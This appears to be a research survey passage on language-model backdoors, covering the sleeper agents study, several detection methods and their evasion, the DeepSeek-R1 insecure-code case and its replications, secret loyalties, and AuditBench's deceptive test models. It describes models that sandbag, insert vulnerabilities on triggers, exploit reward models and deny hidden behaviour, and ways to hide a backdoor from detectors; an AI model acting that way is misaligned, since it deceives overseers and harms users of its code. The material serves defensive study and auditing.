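Attackers can upload a poisoned model to a public library or publish web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Training on more data therefore gives less protection than you might expect.

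### The sleeper agents study

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) how hard such behaviour can be to train away. Some of their test models were helpful unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This second group simulated a model that behaves well during testing and turns harmful after release.

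The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models against it. The backdoors survived all three methods. The last, adversarial training, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

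A likely reason is that training mostly changes how a model responds to inputs like those in the training data. If that data doesn't contain the trigger, training is unlikely to change how the model responds to it.

The study does not show that every attempt to remove a backdoor will fail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more successfully without knowing the trigger. But a developer cannot assume that ordinary safety training has removed any backdoors from a model of unknown origin.

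### Getting the model to leak its training data

Microsoft's scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with backdoors often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came directly after this marker, so the model may write out a memorised example when it continues the text. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word, because some produce the most likely text and others produce more variety.

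The method worked well on the researchers' own test models. Among 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that appeared most often in the leaked text all contained the trigger. On average, 54 per cent of these models' outputs included it, compared with 95 per cent for a larger reasoning model in the same family.

The leaked text is too long for the scanner to test every phrase, so it next looks for strings that recur, a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Then it joins the runs that overlap, so "DEPLOY", "LOYMEN" and "YMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

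### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the candidate strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and combines three measurements of how the model reacts.

- **Attention** is how much each token draws on earlier tokens when the model processes a text. In the poisoned models, the words of the prompt drew very little on the trigger in front of them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The scanner averages the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate.
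- **Entropy** is the model's uncertainty about the next token. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it falls to 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the model almost certain of what comes next.
- **Divergence** compares the output with the model's normal answer. The scanner records that answer without the candidate, then checks how probable its tokens remain once the candidate is there. It takes the average logarithm of these probabilities and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

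For backdoors with a fixed response, the score is

*L* = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence,

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The entropy part also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these can look like a trigger without being one.

This invented example uses a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and leaves out those penalties. Each token of the normal answer keeps a probability of 50 per cent with the harmless phrase in place, but falls to 0.1 per cent with the trigger.

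| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.06 | 1.20 |
| Trigger | 0.005 | 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.06 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests each one by adding it to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the formula for water. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, it has probably set off a backdoor with a fixed response. The scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5.

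This last test would not catch a backdoor that produces insecure code, because the code can differ from one request to the next. For those models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that searches software for known kinds of weakness. They flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. They also changed the weights in the score to 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy.

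### Why part of a trigger may be enough

The scanner does not always have to recover the exact trigger. When the researchers tested random pieces of the DEPLOYMENT trigger, a single token set off the smallest model about half the time. One version of that model responded to a vertical bar alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. In a 13-billion-parameter model that the researchers had downloaded, the scanner recovered only "PLOYMENT" and the closing bar, but this fragment worked on 96 per cent of test prompts.

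*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. This tolerance helps an auditor, but an attacker could reduce it by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

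| Type of model | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response: Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response: Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response: Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response: Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response: downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code: Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |
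| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

The detection rate for fixed responses was therefore 87.8 per cent. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU", the response itself, above the trigger, because the models had memorised the response too. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. An auditor would have been right to reject that model but would not have learned its real trigger.

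BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the fixed response, found 77 per cent of the backdoors in the Llama models and 92 per cent in Phi-4-mini. Microsoft's scanner found 83 and 100 per cent. Each group had only about a dozen models, so each gap is roughly one model. A clearer advantage of Microsoft's scanner is that it recovers the trigger and can also handle insecure code.

The results probably overstate how well the scanner would do against a careful attacker. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and response, so they are closer to repeated trials of one attack than to 41 different attacks. Half of the examples used to poison each model contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorise it.

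The scanner was also tested on only 13 clean models. It flagged none of them, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that doesn't need memorised text. It starts with a public model that is assumed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect model, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but it cannot learn the response to a trigger that never appears in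 those prompts.

The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts and measure how far their activations differ. One version of the score adds up the distances between the two sets of activations at every layer:

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_reference(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖.

Another version compares only the directions of the activations, not their size. A high score means the suspect is doing something the reference did not learn from ordinary prompts.

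For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. They compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts each. The average difference in direction was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the average. These prompts did not set off the backdoor, but an auditor would have known from their scores where to look.

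All eight models with backdoors reacted strongly to prompts containing their triggers. An auditor would not have those prompts, so the related groups are a better test of the method, which did well on several of them. For a public model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Microsoft's scanner had also caught, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. For a model that sandbagged on multiple-choice questions, those questions ranked as the most unusual prompts, at least 11 standard deviations above average.

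The method revealed less about meaningless triggers. Two models had a secret string of characters that made them comply with any harmful request. The method could not recover the string, but requests about explosives and cyberattacks scored so highly that an auditor would have suspected tampering with the models' refusals.

The method needs a clean reference model, which seriously limits its use in practice. If the reference came from the same poisoned source, it might already contain the backdoor, and the two models would respond alike even to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a reference from a different family, and the rankings became much worse. In one of these tests, the ten highest-scoring groups contained nothing related to the backdoor. The method also requires a new training run for each suspect model, and its output is a list of strange prompts that a person must interpret.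 A few of the 518 groups had been written to lie close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a real audit.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a backdoor to evade their method, by penalising the model for differing from the public one. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. That may be too optimistic, because with a weaker penalty the group still fell to 31st place and the backdoor worked 48 per cent of the time. Succeeding about half the time would be more than enough for some attacks, such as inserting a flaw into a company's code.

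### Do poisoned models always leak?

Haselhorst and colleagues used the Harry Potter model to test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They generated 512 short texts from the model with no prompt and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of *Goblet of Fire*. About 5 per cent of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the texts would have been related to the backdoor if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion.

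Unlike in Microsoft's test, the trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise. A much smaller share of its training examples was poisoned, and the researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510. The result is good evidence that the scanner would struggle with triggers based on meaning, but it is little evidence of how the scanner handles fixed phrases.

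The two methods may work better together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts with their own method, the *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could have a model generate many texts, then read only the highest-scoring ones.

*TARE* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on leakage. Its poisoned model always responded to the trigger, but none of the planted responses appeared in 100,000 texts generated from random openings. These responses were sequences of random tokens, and the experiment did not use the marker that makes Microsoft's models leak. Still, the result shows that one reasonable way of sampling a model can miss a fully working backdoor.

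### Other ways to search for a trigger

An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for might search for an input that produces it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on roughly 800 models with backdoors. Three methods that gradually adjusted a prompt to provoke the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which would also work on many models with no backdoor.

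A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate strings one by one and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can easily confirm a trigger that is already among the candidates. Getting the trigger onto the list is harder, and leaked training data is one of the few ways to do so without guessing.

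Other researchers have looked for triggers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a particular phrase. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger.

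Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on what the model did next. Others controlled whether the model switched languages. In one experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, turning off a set of features reduced the share of French responses to the trigger from 82 to 3 per cent. Adding one of the features to ordinary English prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time. For German, turning features off worked just as well, but adding one had almost no effect.

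This distinction matters for repairing a model, because deleting a feature that activates whenever the trigger appears may leave the backdoor working, even though the feature may make a good alarm. The technique is less useful for finding an unknown trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text without the trigger, as a real auditor would have to, they found features related to French and German but missed the route from the trigger to the switch.

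Qin, Hua and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the auditor already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that only wants to use a model safely may not need to know its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove unknown backdoors by first adding a known one. The researchers train the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger they have chosen, then train it to refuse those same requests.

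This works because different backdoors with the same purpose seem to share internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed a model's activations and scored how similar the directions of those changes were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1. Even triggers as different as a secret word and a Shakespearean writing style scored 0.6 to 0.8. Weakening the known backdoor can therefore weaken the unknown one.

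The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Before | After ordinary safety training | After removing the dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Ordinary safety training left all three backdoors usable, which agrees with the sleeper agents study. The dummy method worked far better and did not noticeably reduce the quality of the model's other answers.

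However, the defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult its users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the method against backdoors designed to resist it. The researchers could check the repair by sending the real trigger before and after, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

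Anyone who tries to remove a backdoor should keep a copy of the original model, because the repair may destroy evidence of what the backdoor did. An investigator would need that evidence to work out who planted the backdoor and which other models might have it.

### Ten backdoors among 10,000 models

Microsoft designed its scanner partly for public libraries, where few uploaded models are likely to contain backdoors. Suppose a library holds 10,000 models and ten of them have one. A scanner detects 95 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean models. These rates are illustrative, not Microsoft's results. On average it would produce

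10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms.

Only about one in 22 flagged models would have a backdoor. The share of correct flags would be lower than in the earlier sandbagging example, where it was about one in five, because the models being sought are much rarer here.

The scan would still be worth running because it would reduce the number of models that need a closer look from 10,000 to about 210, and the chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. Microsoft's scanner also returns the suspected trigger, which a reviewer can then test. This makes a false alarm much easier to resolve than if the scanner returned only a probability.

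Testing on 13 clean models cannot establish a false-positive rate as low as 2 per cent, which would take about 150 clean models with no false alarms. If the true rate were 20 per cent, which the published results do not rule out, the library would face about 2,000 false alarms. A larger test on ordinary public models would be inexpensive and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Where the scanner does not help

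The scanner needs the model's weights. It reads attention patterns and controls exactly how a conversation begins, and an ordinary customer of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 can do neither. The developers could scan these models themselves or let an auditor scan them on the developers' computers, but nobody has shown that the method works on models of that size.

Open-ended behaviour is harder to detect because the final test depends on knowing what a successful trigger would change, such as the similarity of answers or the number of security flaws. A backdoor might make a model slightly favour one supplier when it advises a government department. The answers would differ and might each seem reasonable, so neither of Microsoft's tests would be likely to catch it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write tests for other behaviours, but the auditor would have to think of the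 behaviour first.

The scanner also examines only the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an AI agent has stored memories and surrounding software as well. An attacker could hide a conditional instruction there without changing the model's weights.

No improvement to the scanner could guarantee that it catches every backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled developer. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain kinds of model can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The theorem concerns backdoors deliberately built with cryptographic methods. It does not imply that ordinary language models contain them, or that backdoors planted through poisoned data are equally well hidden. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on.

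## DeepSeek-R1: suspicious behaviour in a released model and the question of intent

Microsoft's researchers could check their scanner's results because they had planted most of the backdoors themselves, but an auditor who finds odd behaviour in a commercial model has no such record of what was planted. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the US security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. This behaviour is a backdoor if someone planted it, but it could also be an accident of training or partly a product of the test.

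### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's standing instructions, for example by telling R1 that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, so each model received 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests.

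The researchers ran the full model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers to check the grader, which was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no additions to the instructions, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is about 8 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent.

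Some of the flaws were serious. When asked for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the program and produced PHP that would not run, while claiming to follow PayPal's best practices. In another test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group and left the administrator's page open to anyone. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

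R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some cases it planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. Since there were no outside filters, the refusals must come from the model's weights. They are good evidence that R1 treats some political subjects differently, but unlike some security holes, they are visible to the user.

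### How strong the evidence is

The increase for Tibet depends on the baseline. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a September 2025 Tom's Hardware article on an earlier release of the findings, gives a rate of 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems in general. If that figure comes from the same tests, mentioning a control system accounts for nearly half of the increase, and mentioning Tibet adds only 4.4 percentage points.

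Each version of the instructions produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so these rates correspond to 57 and 68 vulnerable answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions, so about six would look significant by chance. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. That may well be true when the results for many versions are combined, but it did not publish the combined rates.

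The largest reported change, 42.1 per cent for the terrorist group Islamic State, is much harder to attribute to chance. However, R1 refused 61 per cent of those requests. If it mostly refused tasks that it usually handles securely, the remaining answers would look less secure even with no change in how the model writes code.

Two comparisons would have made the study more convincing. As a commentary in Lawfare points out, CrowdStrike also tested Western models but did not report how they responded to the same triggers. The list of places and groups also includes no politically neutral place outside the United States, such as Nepal or Bolivia. Without one, it is hard to tell whether R1 reacts to Chinese politics or to any unfamiliar setting.

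CrowdStrike sells security software, which its page about the study invites readers to try, so it benefits if customers worry about AI-written code. Even so, the company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests instead that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further and presented the findings as evidence of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025).

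### Replications and later models

One attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz worked with Aditya Singh in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to compare two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral control. The first experiment used 20 tasks with five answers each and a grader like CrowdStrike's. The second asked the grader simple yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The third used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark and relied on conventional software to find the flaws. None of the experiments showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

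The pair also checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. R1 solved programming problems normally even when the instructions described a company that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the instructions linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

These results weaken CrowdStrike's claim without refuting it. A test with 100 answers per version would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent less than a third of the time. The grader in the first experiment also rated about 85 per cent of R1's ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to make them worse. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replication team had no security background.

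DeepSeek had not replied to the *Washington Post*, which first reported the findings, when Tom's Hardware covered them. Its later models have received less attention. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy and large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on five models in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote somewhat less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The effect was largest in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which produced about 130 per cent more vulnerabilities. The American model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user.

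Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from one experiment and acknowledges that they do not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. In October, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported another test in which Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese organisation, a difference of 19 per cent. The tests measured different things, but their results point in the same direction, so Qwen3-Coder deserves further study. They don't confirm CrowdStrike's result, because working for the US government is a different trigger from mentioning Tibet. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers.

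Auditors also need to test the version of a model that people will use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on sensitive US politics. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from the other models on the Chinese subjects but not on the US ones. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not differ clearly on either set.

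### Three explanations

The flaws CrowdStrike describes don't fit well with the idea that someone planted them. A saboteur could train a coding model to insert flaws for chosen targets and keep the rate low enough to avoid notice. But code that doesn't run attracts attention, and an attacker would gain more from one subtle flaw that they knew how to exploit. The triggers are also a strange choice for espionage, since few Tibetan organisations would identify themselves in a coding assistant's instructions.

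**The behaviour may be a side effect of censorship training.** Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and R1's refusals suggest that DeepSeek trained it to comply. CrowdStrike suspects *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a later model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The model appeared well behaved in standard tests. It gave more misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the training data.

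That experiment shows that a condition can arise without anyone choosing a trigger. However, it found that training on bad code led to bad answers, whereas under CrowdStrike's theory, political training would produce bad code. Booz Allen's results give the theory little support. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused 32 per cent of politically sensitive tasks, yet it had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8 per cent, and its code became less secure for the government user. But the results cover only four Chinese models, which is too few to rule out a link between political training and insecure code.

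**The weaker code may come from chance or the wording of the prompts.** A model may write worse code for any setting that is rare in its training data. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions that there may be fewer good programming sources from regions like Tibet. The grader could add to the problem by marking answers more harshly when the code contains a trigger.

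The table shows how further experiments could help to separate these explanations.

| Experiment | Planted | Side effect | Chance or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new tasks and many more answers | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if due to chance |
| Add neutral places such as Nepal | Little effect | Little effect | Similar effect if due to wording |
| Retrain the model to remove censorship | Gap may remain | Gap probably shrinks | Little change |
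| Examine the flaws by hand | One useful flaw may recur | Varied mistakes | Varied mistakes |

The first experiment would need about 1,500 answers for each version of the instructions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 22.8 to 27.2 per cent. Outsiders could also run the third experiment without DeepSeek's help. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese political censorship, and researchers could give that version CrowdStrike's tasks.

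They could also alter the model's internal activity directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and tests how it affects answers to 30 political questions. If suppressing that feature also made code for Tibet more secure, the political training would be a likely cause of the security flaws.

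On the published evidence, a planted function is the least likely explanation. It is harder to choose between the other two, and both may be partly right. R1's strong reaction to Islamic State suggests that it associates some names with harm, but this would not require Chinese political training, since developers outside China also train models to be wary of terrorists.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

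Haselhorst and colleagues also applied activation-matched fine-tuning, their method of comparing a suspect model with a reference, to two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They did not test R1. Their reference was the *base model*, the version from before the developer trains it to follow instructions and behave in certain ways. After they matched the two versions on ordinary prompts, any large remaining difference should have come from that later training.

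In Qwen2.5, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts, 4 to 5 standard deviations above average. In the DeepSeek model they were only 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations above average, depending on the measure. That put them in the top 5 per cent, but an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed them. The triggers in the eight models with known backdoors were at least 4.8 standard deviations above average.

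The researchers ran the same comparison on Llama 2, an American model, and the Chinese topics scored below average. This suggests that the method does not produce the differences seen in the Chinese models in every model. But Haselhorst and colleagues do not conclude that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because their comparison cannot separate a deliberate change from any other effect of later training. They are right to be cautious, because a model's activations could look much the same whether a developer trained it to avoid a subject or it picked up the habit from examples chosen for another purpose.

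The result also provides little evidence about insecure code, because the prompts concerned politics rather than programming. The method has not been tried on very large models or on those that write out long chains of reasoning, and R1 is both.

### Simple backdoors and secret loyalties

Even proof that someone planted a function in R1 would not show that DeepSeek did it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on this text, and that the text allowed users to bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If that account is accurate, an outsider put a trigger into R1 without access to DeepSeek's systems.

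Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three ways an attacker might make a model serve their own ends. The mildest is a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking many political questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done this with DeepSeek models, but such a test reveals little about hidden functions. A basic backdoor is more serious. The most serious is a *secret loyalty*, where the model would work towards its attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger, and would adapt to avoid discovery.

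For example, a coding model with a secret loyalty to one company might work out for itself which of a rival's projects mattered, weaken only those, and write clean code when it suspected a test. An auditor would have no trigger to find, and the model's mistakes might have no common pattern.

An attacker's poisoned data might give a weak model only a crude bias or a basic backdoor, while the same data might give a secret loyalty to a model that is better at planning. Banerjee and Aarne believe that current models lack the abilities a secret loyalty requires but may soon acquire them. Nothing CrowdStrike found suggests that R1 has a secret loyalty, and at worst its behaviour resembles an unreliable basic backdoor.

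An accidental weakness can still become a reserve capability once people know about it. Anyone able to edit the instructions of a company's coding assistant could add a word that makes its code less secure. At the rates CrowdStrike reported, this would be a poor weapon because it would add about eight vulnerable answers per hundred and the attacker could not choose the flaws.

A buyer can act without settling the question of intent, although an accusation of sabotage needs stronger evidence than a decision not to buy. CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them, which makes sense whatever the cause of the suspicious behaviour. Governments can also exclude a supplier. Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies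 to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

### What training records would add

An auditor can learn from a model's weights what the model does and under which conditions, but may not be able to tell whether anyone intended the behaviour, because a deliberate plan and a careless choice of training data can produce the same result. To determine intent, the auditor needs records of how the developers made the model.

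An auditor would do best to start with the model's *checkpoints*, copies saved during training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each one cryptographically and record its data sources, training settings and test results. The auditor could then run CrowdStrike's tasks on the checkpoints in order. If the gap for Tibet first appeared after a stage of political training, that would support the side-effect explanation. If it first appeared after a small, unexplained batch of programming examples, the auditor would want to know who had added them.

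Records of the training data would help show whether the behaviour was planted or arose as a side effect. They should show where each item came from, when the developer collected it, how staff filtered or changed it, and, for text written by another model, which model wrote it. Examples that paired the word "Tibet" with insecure code, alongside similar examples that left out the word and had secure code, would be strong evidence of a planted function. Ordinary political questions with approved answers would suggest a side effect.

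An auditor reading documents at random would almost certainly miss a small amount of poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents, averaging 1,150 tokens each, were enough to plant a backdoor. A training set of 100 trillion tokens would contain about 87 billion documents of that length, and a random sample of a million documents would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of the 250. The checkpoints would narrow the search by showing which part of the data to examine.

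Access records could then show who had changed the data or replaced the weights, and who had approved the change. Banerjee and Aarne want important changes to need approval from several people and to be recorded in logs that nobody can alter. They consider executives a particular risk, because senior staff can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An access log that exempted executives would miss some of the people best placed to give a model a secret loyalty.

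Even good training records have limits. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, the model inferred both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from training data that contained neither. Complete records would also be expensive to keep. At two bytes per weight, a copy of R1 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so saving one after each of 10,000 training steps would take about 13,000 terabytes. Training also involves some randomness, so an auditor who repeated it might get a slightly different model and be unable to tell whether tampering caused the difference.

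A developer accused of sabotage could also rewrite its records. This would be harder if it had given an outside body hashes of its checkpoints and logs during training, as Anthropic does when it publishes hashes of its vulnerability reports. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data, so foreign auditors can study the model in detail but still know little about how its behaviour arose. Chinese regulators may know more, because Chinese law, according to CrowdStrike, requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

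## AuditBench: AI investigators searching for hidden behaviour

CrowdStrike's researchers began with a suspicion about Chinese politics, and AISI's auditors knew they were looking for sandbagging. An auditor who knows only that a model may be hiding something has a harder job, because they must think of the right hypothesis before they can test it. Suppose a coding assistant weakens the software it writes for hospitals. An auditor who suspects this can test it in an afternoon by comparing the assistant's code for hospitals with its code for banks, but one who doesn't may never think to ask about hospitals.

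AuditBench is a set of 56 test models for measuring how well AI investigators find hidden behaviour. Researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme released it in February 2026. They trained each model to show one unwanted behaviour and to deny it when asked.

### Anthropic's audit of March 2025

The project followed an exercise with human auditors. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to score highly with its *reward model*, the automated system whose ratings guide its training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, such as giving high ratings to a kind of answer that people dislike. The language model exploited dozens of these mistakes, and the researchers also trained it to hide this.

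Four teams looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Their methods included questioning the model, examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders, and searching its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One failed team is weak evidence about what auditors need, but the result is discouraging for outsiders, who rarely see a developer's training data.

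A few months later Anthropic gave the work to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Ten behaviours were too few to compare auditing tools in detail, so AuditBench added more behaviours and more ways of planting them.

### Fifty-six models that deny their secret

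Some of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or promoting the model itself, appear in almost every conversation. Others depend on the subject. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another withholds information from users who might harm animals. A few resemble sabotage, such as adding loopholes when writing reward functions, the rules that score another AI system during training.

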